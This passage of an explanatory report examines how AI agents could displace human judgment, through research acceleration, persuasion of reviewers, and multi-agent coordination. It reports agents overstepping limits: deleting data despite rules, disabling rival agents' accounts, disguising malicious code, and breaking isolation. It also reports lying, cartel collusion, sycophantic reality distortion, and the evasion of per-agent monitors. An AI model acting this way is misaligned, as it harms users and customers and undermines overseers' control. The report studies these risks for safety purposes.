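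Crane had not authorised the deletion and had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. The rules did not prevent it, just as the user's request had not prevented Operator's purchase. Most of these details come from Crane, who had reason to blame the suppliers. But the AI Incident Database records that Railway later helped recover the data and patched its safeguards, which supports the view that access was a large part of the problem.

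### Why AI research is a special case

AI research is largely software work, but unlike repairing a checkout page, it produces better AI. An agent that improves how companies train models could make its successors better at programming, persuasion and planning, and those successors might then make the next improvement faster. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.

The steps that agents cannot speed up limit how fast the loop can run. If agents did 80 percent of the work on a new model instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, progress would be five times as fast. It could go no faster until agents took over some of the remaining 20 percent, which might include deciding which experiments are worth running.

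In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or release a system. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

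A pilot experiment gives a rough idea of how newer models affect researchers' speed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. However, the task was to improve a single number that a computer could measure, which is the kind of work agents do best.

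The evidence on whole companies conflicts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential material from the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), with AI probably causing most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate.

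In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Yet in late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term to mean AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. Self-improvement in this loose sense can happen while people still take part in most code changes, but the two accounts remain hard to reconcile on how much difference it makes.

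The models that outsiders have tested still seem unable to fully automate AI research. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought the model probably could not do so, but was not certain. Agents could gain real authority over research decisions before full automation is possible, if they propose the experiments, run them and summarise the results.

OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also work on safety, for example by helping to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This is a good reason to want one. But checking whether a model has the intended goals is much harder to automate than checking whether it trains faster, so agents may speed up the development of new models before they speed up the research needed to trust them.

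## Persuasion and influence over the people who decide

An agent that cannot do something itself may be able to persuade a person to do it. Suppose the shop owner's agent has no password for the public server. It can still argue that the new checkout page should go live tonight, and the owner can then log in and publish it. The owner keeps the formal authority and carries out the action, but the agent has changed what the owner chooses. Restricting the actions an agent can take itself gives little protection against this, because the agent only needs to communicate with one person who can take them.

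### Informing, persuading, manipulating and deceiving

Suppose the owner is choosing between two payment companies. The agent informs the owner if it lists both companies' fees and leaves the choice to the owner. It persuades if it argues for one company with evidence the owner can check. It manipulates if it plays on the owner's fear of bankruptcy until the owner signs just to end the worry. It deceives if it invents a hidden fee at the other company.

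*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. It treats deception as a special case of manipulation, and coercion as separate because it removes options by force. These distinctions matter for displacement because an owner who signs out of fear has not kept their own judgment, while one who checks the evidence and agrees has, much like the insurance manager who approved most proposals after examining them.

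AI models can influence people without being asked to persuade them. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026) audited five models for persuasive strategies that appear in everyday advice when nobody has asked for persuasion. An agent that mentions only one company's advantages may therefore influence the owner even if its developer never intended it to.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. One version of the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or fear. Another version had the same kind of goal but no such instructions. A comparison group read one-sided information cards.

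In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the first version's responses contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8 percent of the second's. Both versions strengthened more people's views than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On health supplements, though, the version with manipulative instructions reversed more people's preferences. The frequency of manipulative techniques is therefore a poor predictor of how many people's minds a model will change.

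### What makes a conversation persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports much larger experiments. In these, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their final ratings differed by an average of 9.4 points from those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

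The most persuasive of eight strategies was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. Training with ten times the computing power would add about 1.6 points.

Training aimed at persuasion made a larger difference for small models. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, then sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024. People with modest resources could therefore build a strong persuader without a leading company's help.

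The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Across all the experiments, an automated checker rated 81 percent of the models' factual claims accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. For a later version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were rated accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other strategies. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

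The false claims do not seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A plausible explanation for the false claims is that a model instructed to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones.

An earlier experiment seemed to show that personal information matters much more. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a human or GPT-4 online for ten minutes. Some opponents knew the participant's age, gender, education, politics and similar details. GPT-4 with these details raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2 percent compared with a human who lacked them. Odds of 1.81 to 1 mean GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4 percent of the time, excluding ties. GPT-4 without the details was not significantly better than a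 human.

The original article also reported a statistically significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the personal details, but this was a calculation error. The *Author Correction* (2026) gives a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the experiment cannot establish that the details helped. Together with the small effect in the larger experiments, this suggests that basic facts about a stranger add little to persuasion. These results are weaker evidence about how much an assistant would gain from what it could learn by working with someone for a year.

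### AI against skilled humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders. Those in the skilled groups competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. Participants discussed a UK policy issue by text and did not know whether their partner was human. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved it.

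| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues supplied a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | Practice against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

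No individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI average. The main reason seems to be speed. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the AI lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

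These results are good evidence that AI is better than skilled humans at persuading strangers by text. They do not cover speech, meetings or persuaders whom the audience already knows. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. All the models tested were more persuasive on immigration than a human advocate, but the models held a conversation, while the human appeared only in a video of up to a minute.

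### From opinions to actions

An AI that is good at changing people's opinions is not necessarily good at getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign.

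Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. Someone who leans towards a proposal may therefore need only a little encouragement to act on it.

AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. In the comparison with skilled humans, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

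Most of these effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the expert comparison five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

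### The sceptical case

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a topic they might otherwise have ignored. Outside an experiment, a persuader has to compete for attention with work, family and other messages. If rival campaigns use equally good AI, their effects may also partly cancel out.

The best evidence for the sceptics is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

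The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 0.49 points. In a ballot on the policy, the hidden persuasion would have changed the vote by roughly 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have changed it by roughly 21 points.

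Part of the gap is due to lack of opportunity, since the chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations and four in ten people never encountered it. But even those who encountered it moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. The hidden persuasion also led users to rate the chatbot as more biased and made them less willing to keep using it.

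This is strong evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change a country's politics with a few lines of hidden instructions. Velez and colleagues chose a topic on which opinions should be easy to change, so opinions on a heated election issue would probably be harder to change. But they deliberately kept their chatbot restrained, so a company that trained a model specifically to persuade might do better.

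### When people ask for the influence

One reply to the sceptics is that people often ask an assistant for advice, which gives it opportunities to influence them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not match their values.

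A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm:

- Reality distortion, as when Claude confirms a user's belief that relatives and government agents are spying on them.
- Value judgment distortion, as when a user asks whether a partner is a bad person and accepts the verdict.
- Action distortion, as when Claude writes a break-up message and the user sends it unchanged.

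Claude models classified the conversations, and over 95 percent of their ratings fell within one severity level of a human's. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. The rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software development.

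Signs of actual harm were less common. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 percent, they seemed to have acted against their values, such as by sending a message and then telling Claude "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never return to mention it.

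Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, but above average when a user had adopted a false belief, presumably because the user did not know it was false. A company that trained its models only on such ratings could therefore reward the distortions. The researchers also found that a model of the kind Anthropic uses to score responses in training neither strongly encouraged nor reliably discouraged such behaviour.

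In these cases, reality distortion most often happened through flattery, with users asking for confirmation and Claude providing it. Few of the cases look like a system imposing its will. Still, signs of actual harm were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or had become attached to it. This is only a correlation, but it fits the view that a trusted adviser has more influence than a stranger with a political message.

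### Influence over one gatekeeper

Influence over gatekeepers, the people whose approval an action needs, matters more for displacing human decision-making than influence over the public. Gatekeepers include code reviewers, managers who sign off spending and officials who grant licences. A system that can regularly convince the one manager who releases payments effectively controls those payments. A system that changes 1 percent of the votes in an election would decide the result only if it was close, and the winners would still make their own decisions.

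The obstacles that limited hidden persuasion in the field experiment are also weaker when a reviewer decides whether to approve an agent's proposal. Basic income rarely came up in ordinary conversation, but a reviewer has to read the proposal. The agent can also argue openly for the action it recommends. People in the openly persuasive conversation readily recognised that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, yet it shifted their views about ten times as far as the hidden persuasion did. Fading matters less too, because the effect only has to last until the reviewer approves the action.

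An agent may also get many attempts to persuade a reviewer. Suppose the reviewer would wrongly approve a harmful change 5 percent of the time after hearing the agent's best argument. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one approval would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance could be lower if the reviewer recognises a rejected proposal and becomes suspicious, or higher if the reviewer gets tired of refusing and gives in.

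Reviewers have weaknesses that an agent could exploit even without intending to. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people tend to accept automated suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, and agree more often if they see the system's answer before forming their own. Agents also produce more text than a reviewer can properly check. This volume is a particular concern because AI's persuasive advantage over skilled humans seems to come from the number of claims it makes. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong goals could use persuasion on the people who audit it. An agent might also target people outside the organisation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that agents in a 2026 test took unsanctioned action directed at real people.

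Gatekeepers would probably resist persuasion better than the participants in these experiments, because many are experts, can ask colleagues and will have to answer for a mistake. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). People also have some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders won people over in 82 percent of first trials when they argued for the truth and 60 percent when they argued for something false. Even so, a reviewer who accepted 60 percent of false arguments would offer little protection.

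Whether long relationships make an AI more persuasive is less certain. The participants in the field experiment had used their chatbot for weeks, and those who trusted it did not change their views significantly more than the others. But they had little reason to rely on it for views on economic policy. A manager who has followed an agent's purchasing advice for a year, mostly with good results, has a much better reason to accept the next recommendation and less reason to check it.

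An organisation can make its reviewers harder to persuade. It could limit how much an agent writes in support of a request, although too strict a limit would hide facts the reviewer needs. It could also have a second AI system give the reviewer the case against each important request. This would help only if the second system had its own sources of information and did not cooperate with the first.

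## Coordination among many agents

An AI system that makes requests and a second one that gives a reviewer the case against each request already form a small team of agents. Larger teams divide the work itself, usually because a job is too big for one agent's context window or would take one agent too long. They can produce far more than a person can read, so the people in charge have to decide which parts to trust without reading them.

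### How a team of agents works

In most designed teams, one agent, the orchestrator, divides the work among the others and combines their results. Suppose the shop owner wants the whole website in Spanish. The orchestrator gives the product pages to one agent, the checkout to another and the customer emails to a third. They work at the same time, each on its own copy of the files. Another agent tests each part, and the orchestrator merges the parts that pass.

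Coordination is easiest when the parts of a task depend little on one another. If the checkout agent renames a button that the emails mention, both parts can pass their own tests even though the emails now use the wrong name. The team therefore needs a shared record of who is doing what. On a suitable task, it may need very little human help. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a processor, without active human intervention. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000.

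A designed team has one owner, who can set its goal, read its records and shut it down. Agents also meet without a common owner, as when the shop's purchasing agent bargains with the sales agents of three suppliers. Nobody has assigned their roles or can stop all of them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) therefore treats agents under a single governance as a separate class. But agents with one owner can still lack a common plan. The AI Village experiment, which Kozobarich followed as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, gives agents a shared goal, separate computers and a group chat, and observes what they do.

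### The Fermat project

In August 2026, dozens of agents running an unreleased Anthropic model took 11 days to rewrite a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. People had expected this to take years. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Wiles's proof, published in 1995, was the first correct one and ran to 129 pages.

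Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The project succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. The platform breaks a large theorem into small pieces that agents can prove in parallel, and records which pieces depend on which, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). Agents could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. Each proof had its own file, so the agents did not overwrite one another's work.

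The agents also checked one another's work. Lean rejects faulty proofs, but it cannot stop an agent from spending days trying to prove a false statement, so other agents usually examined a statement before anyone worked on it. Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, describes how one agent approved a false statement on the final morning. A second agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about.

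A small team at Anthropic started the run, and one researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents which part to prioritise. People wrote no mathematics and no Lean code except the one-line statement of the theorem.

The 30-hour proof by Anthropic's newest model was a second run of the same project. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), one lead agent and 999 helpers finished in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database. They produced a third as much text as the first run's team, and their proof was one-seventh as long. However, the second run used a different model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first run, so the improvement was not due only to the larger team.

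According to Martin, each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. Anthropic combined these safeguards because it had found that no single one was enough to contain a team of agents. Martin concludes that such teams can do ambitious work within carefully designed safety boundaries. That is encouraging, but work on a proof is unusually easy to contain because it requires no customers, money or internet access, all of which a team running a shop would need.

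### What coordination adds

A thousand agents do more than one agent even if they don't coordinate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested what coordination adds by comparing two ways of searching open-source software for security flaws. In one, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. In the other, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new.

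With the Claude Mythos Preview model, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the coordinated agents generated about four times as much text. The independent agents also had to search within the core code, while roughly half of the flaws the coordinated agents found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found a similar number of flaws for the same amount of text.

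Coordination therefore did not make the search much more efficient, but it changed which flaws the agents found. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The coordinated agents built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and moved to places where flaws were easier to find. They thus set priorities that a human manager would otherwise have set.

### What one person could have read

The agents in the 11-day Fermat run generated about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, or very roughly 4.5 billion words. The 13 million lines of Lean were only part of that output. One person reviewing the run as it happened, for eight hours a day, would have had 88 hours to read it all.

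| What the person reads | Pace | Share read in 88 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The Lean code, skimmed | One line a second | 2.4 percent |
| The Lean code, read with some care | Ten lines a minute | 0.4 percent |
| Everything the agents wrote | 250 words a minute | 0.03 percent |

Even someone who read the statements of the 29,511 theorems but not the proofs would have had less than 11 seconds for each. In the second run, a person who stayed awake for all 28.7 hours could have spent about 103 seconds on each of the 1,000 agents.

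Nobody needed to read most of the proof, because Lean had checked it. A reviewer only had to know that the final statement was Fermat's Last Theorem, that the proof assumed nothing beyond the standard axioms, and that the checker worked. Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library.

The checker itself can fail. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made an invalid proof of the same theorem appear correct. The bug does not make the agents' proof wrong, and Anthropic had also run that proof through two independent checkers. But an error in the checker matters much more when nobody can read the proof.

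Most work has no such checker. If a thousand agents chose suppliers or wrote advertisements, a manager would still have only seconds for each decision and would have to rely on samples and summaries, which an agent might write. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) reports that the company's engineers have sent agents to fix 500 bugs independently, and that some staff have an agent whose only job is to decide which messages people should see. Such an agent saves attention, but it could withhold important information, like the police officer who left the alibi video out of the file. The article also mentions a simpler remedy, limiting how much work the agents do each day so that people can keep up with the reviews.

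### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts multi-agent failures into three types. In miscoordination, agents have compatible goals but get in one another's way. In conflict, their goals clash and they harm one another or the people around them. In collusion, they cooperate when they should not. Anthropic produced all three in experiments with its own models.

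In an experiment on miscoordination, agents submitted jobs to a system that could handle only a limited number. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A single agent that checked the queue often would have done little harm.

Agents also miscoordinated when they built a computer game together. Teams running the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models proposed hundreds of conflicting code changes, then abandoned most of them. Teams running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided these conflicts mainly by having each agent work in its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 teams both shared code and merged most of their changes, but even their games were bad. Naming one agent chief executive made little difference.

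To study conflict, the researchers told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. None knew about the others at first. The agents soon treated one another as saboteurs. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. In 120 trials with each model, most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 percent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out.

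Agents can also displace human judgment when they agree to a truce. In several trials, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to see which version ran fastest. The agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losers then gave up the task their user had set them. The conflict ended peacefully, but the agents had chosen the language without asking any of the people who had instructed them.

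The collusion experiment was a pricing game with three to eight agents acting as sellers. All paid the same wholesale price, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

Training seems to affect such behaviour. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a simulated business contest in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training Claude for business tasks and to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

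### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

The sellers did not need to talk to keep prices high. Suppose four sellers each pay $10 for a product, and 100 customers buy from whoever is cheapest. If all four charge $14, each earns $100 a round. A seller that cuts its price to $13.90 wins every customer and earns $390 that round, but if the others respond by dropping to $10, nobody earns anything after that. Staying at $14 earns each seller $400 over four rounds, so a patient seller does not cut its price.

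Charging $14 is harmless when one shop does it, but together the four shops cost customers $400 a round compared with selling at cost. The harm comes from how the agents respond to one another, so testing one agent alone cannot reveal it and would show only a seller pursuing an ordinary goal.

False reports can also spread through a group without any agent intending harm. Suppose one of the shop's agents sees a backup file and records "backup checked" without trying to restore it. A second agent reads the record and deletes the old copy to save space. A third tells the owner that the data is safe. Each step seems reasonable given the one before, but the shop may have no working backup.

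Anthropic tested how well agents resist false reports. An agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar from the contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 percent.

Groups can also ignore true reports. In another experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 percent, which is worse than chance. A manager who treated the group's agreement as four independent opinions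 would trust it far too much.

Teams of agents can also behave less responsibly than their members do alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) compared single agents with teams on ten consulting proposals and two software projects, one of which was a tool for prioritising patients with possible sepsis. Agents in teams were less likely to look for safety failures in the system as a whole, and more likely to ignore or explain away those that arose. The gap between teams and single agents was not reliably smaller for more capable models. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about teams with business goals.

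These results are a problem for monitoring because developers usually monitor agents one at a time. If agents split a harmful job into harmless-looking parts, a monitor that examines each agent separately may approve every part. Anderson also cites a proof that agents can each be willing to accept correction while the group resists it. Attempts to isolate agents can also fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, in a 2026 incident at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

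### When agents can check one another

Many agents could also be safer than one, especially if different companies make them, because one agent may catch another's mistake or misconduct. If three reviewers each miss 10 percent of harmful changes, and their misses are independent, only 0.1 percent of harmful changes will get past all three.

Copies of one model are unlikely to be that independent. Suppose 8 percent of harmful changes fool every copy. Two extra reviewers then reduce the share that gets through only from 10 percent to about 8 percent. Anthropic saw how alike copies can be when 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the game's code. A shared environment can also make agents fail together. Anderson warns that if something in a company's codebase causes one agent to misbehave, it may affect every agent that reads it. He recommends using monitors from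 a different family of models.

Anthropic's experiments used only Claude models, so they do not show how much combining models from different companies would help. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and may share some blind spots. Three different models may also all conclude that the data is safe if they read the same false "backup checked" record, whereas a single agent that tries to restore the backup will find the problem. Likewise, the second agent in the Fermat run caught the false statement because it did a calculation, even though it ran on the same model as the first.

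Clear responsibility also helps. In Jones's experiments, making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system restored the behaviour of a single agent, as did having the coordinating agent publish a written safety specification. Asking agents to criticise one another's work or discuss it in a group chat did not do so reliably.

Using agents from different companies does little to prevent collusion when all the agents gain from it. Another company's seller agent can read the same price list and has the same reason to keep prices high. A buyer's agent has a reason to expose the sellers, but it can protect customers only if it can buy elsewhere or report the prices to someone with the power to intervene.

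## Which combinations of abilities are enough

Programming, persuasion and coordination each give an agent some influence, but few decisions depend on one ability alone. To publish a checkout page that the shop owner would reject, an agent has to write working code and get it onto the live site. Researchers have published several lists of the abilities that could make an AI system dangerous. Most of these lists concern large-scale disasters, but they are a reasonable place to start.

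### Four published lists

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed that developers test their models for nine capabilities that could contribute to tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They expected the riskiest cases to combine several capabilities, and called for research into which combinations would be worst. They pointed out that a system can get a missing ability from its user, from hired workers or from another AI system. The absence of one of the nine capabilities is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

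Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used three broad conditions:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, business strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: that model is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

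A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use the answers in its plans. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, makes plans but is not strategically aware, because it models only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not meet the planning condition unless it writes the plan to advance some objective. Carlsmith does not require a system to match humans at everything, and allows a team of smaller systems to meet the conditions together even if none of them does alone.

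Two newer lists were published in February 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes seven abilities relevant to loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, stop or correct an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats, and proposes seven indicators to monitor. The table groups the entries by subject.

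| Subject | Shevlane and colleagues | Carlsmith | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Long-horizon planning | Agentic planning | Agentic capabilities | Part of scheming |
| Knowledge of its situation | Situational awareness | Strategic awareness | Situational awareness | – |
| Influence over people | Persuasion and manipulation; deception; political strategy | An example of advanced capability | Persuasion; deception; theory of mind | Manipulation; deception |
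| Avoiding control | Part of cyber-offence and self-proliferation | – | Oversight evasion | Scheming; self-preserving behaviour |
| Resources and copies | Self-proliferation | – | Autonomous replication and adaptation | Unauthorised resource acquisition |
| Technical power | Cyber-offence; weapons acquisition; AI development | Examples of advanced capability | – | – |
| Unintended goals | – | – | – | Goal misgeneralisation; model and behaviour drift |

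All four lists include planning and influence over people in some form. None has a separate entry for ordinary programming, partly because Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out generally useful skills. Coordination also gets little attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions delegating tasks as part of agentic capabilities, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention working with other AI systems as part of manipulation. An agent could therefore score low on most of these lists and still run much of a company's software.

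### Abilities and tendencies

Most of the indicators that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose describe a system's tendencies rather than its abilities. Self-preserving behaviour, for example, means acting to avoid shutdown or replacement. Goal misgeneralisation, which is not an ability either, happens when a system learns an unintended goal that produced the right behaviour in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

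Deception can be an ability, such as telling a convincing lie, or a tendency, such as lying to the shop owner without being asked. A change in one does not imply a change in the other. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute found that success rates on the institute's self-copying tests rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, but it found no evidence yet of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. A single score that combined ability and tendency would hide this difference.

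As a cautious shortcut, Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers assume the worst about a model's tendencies. Developers would treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, supposing that a malicious user controlled it or that the model itself had harmful aims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats ability and tendency as separate requirements for loss of control, and adds that people must also deploy the system where it has access and opportunity.

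An AI system can displace human judgment with far fewer abilities than these lists suggest. If a warehouse manager follows an agent's staffing plans without reading them, the agent only needs to produce plausible plans, and it may be entirely honest. The lists are a better guide to unauthorized action, where the system has to overcome resistance, than to cases where people hand over decisions or stop checking.

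### Supporting abilities

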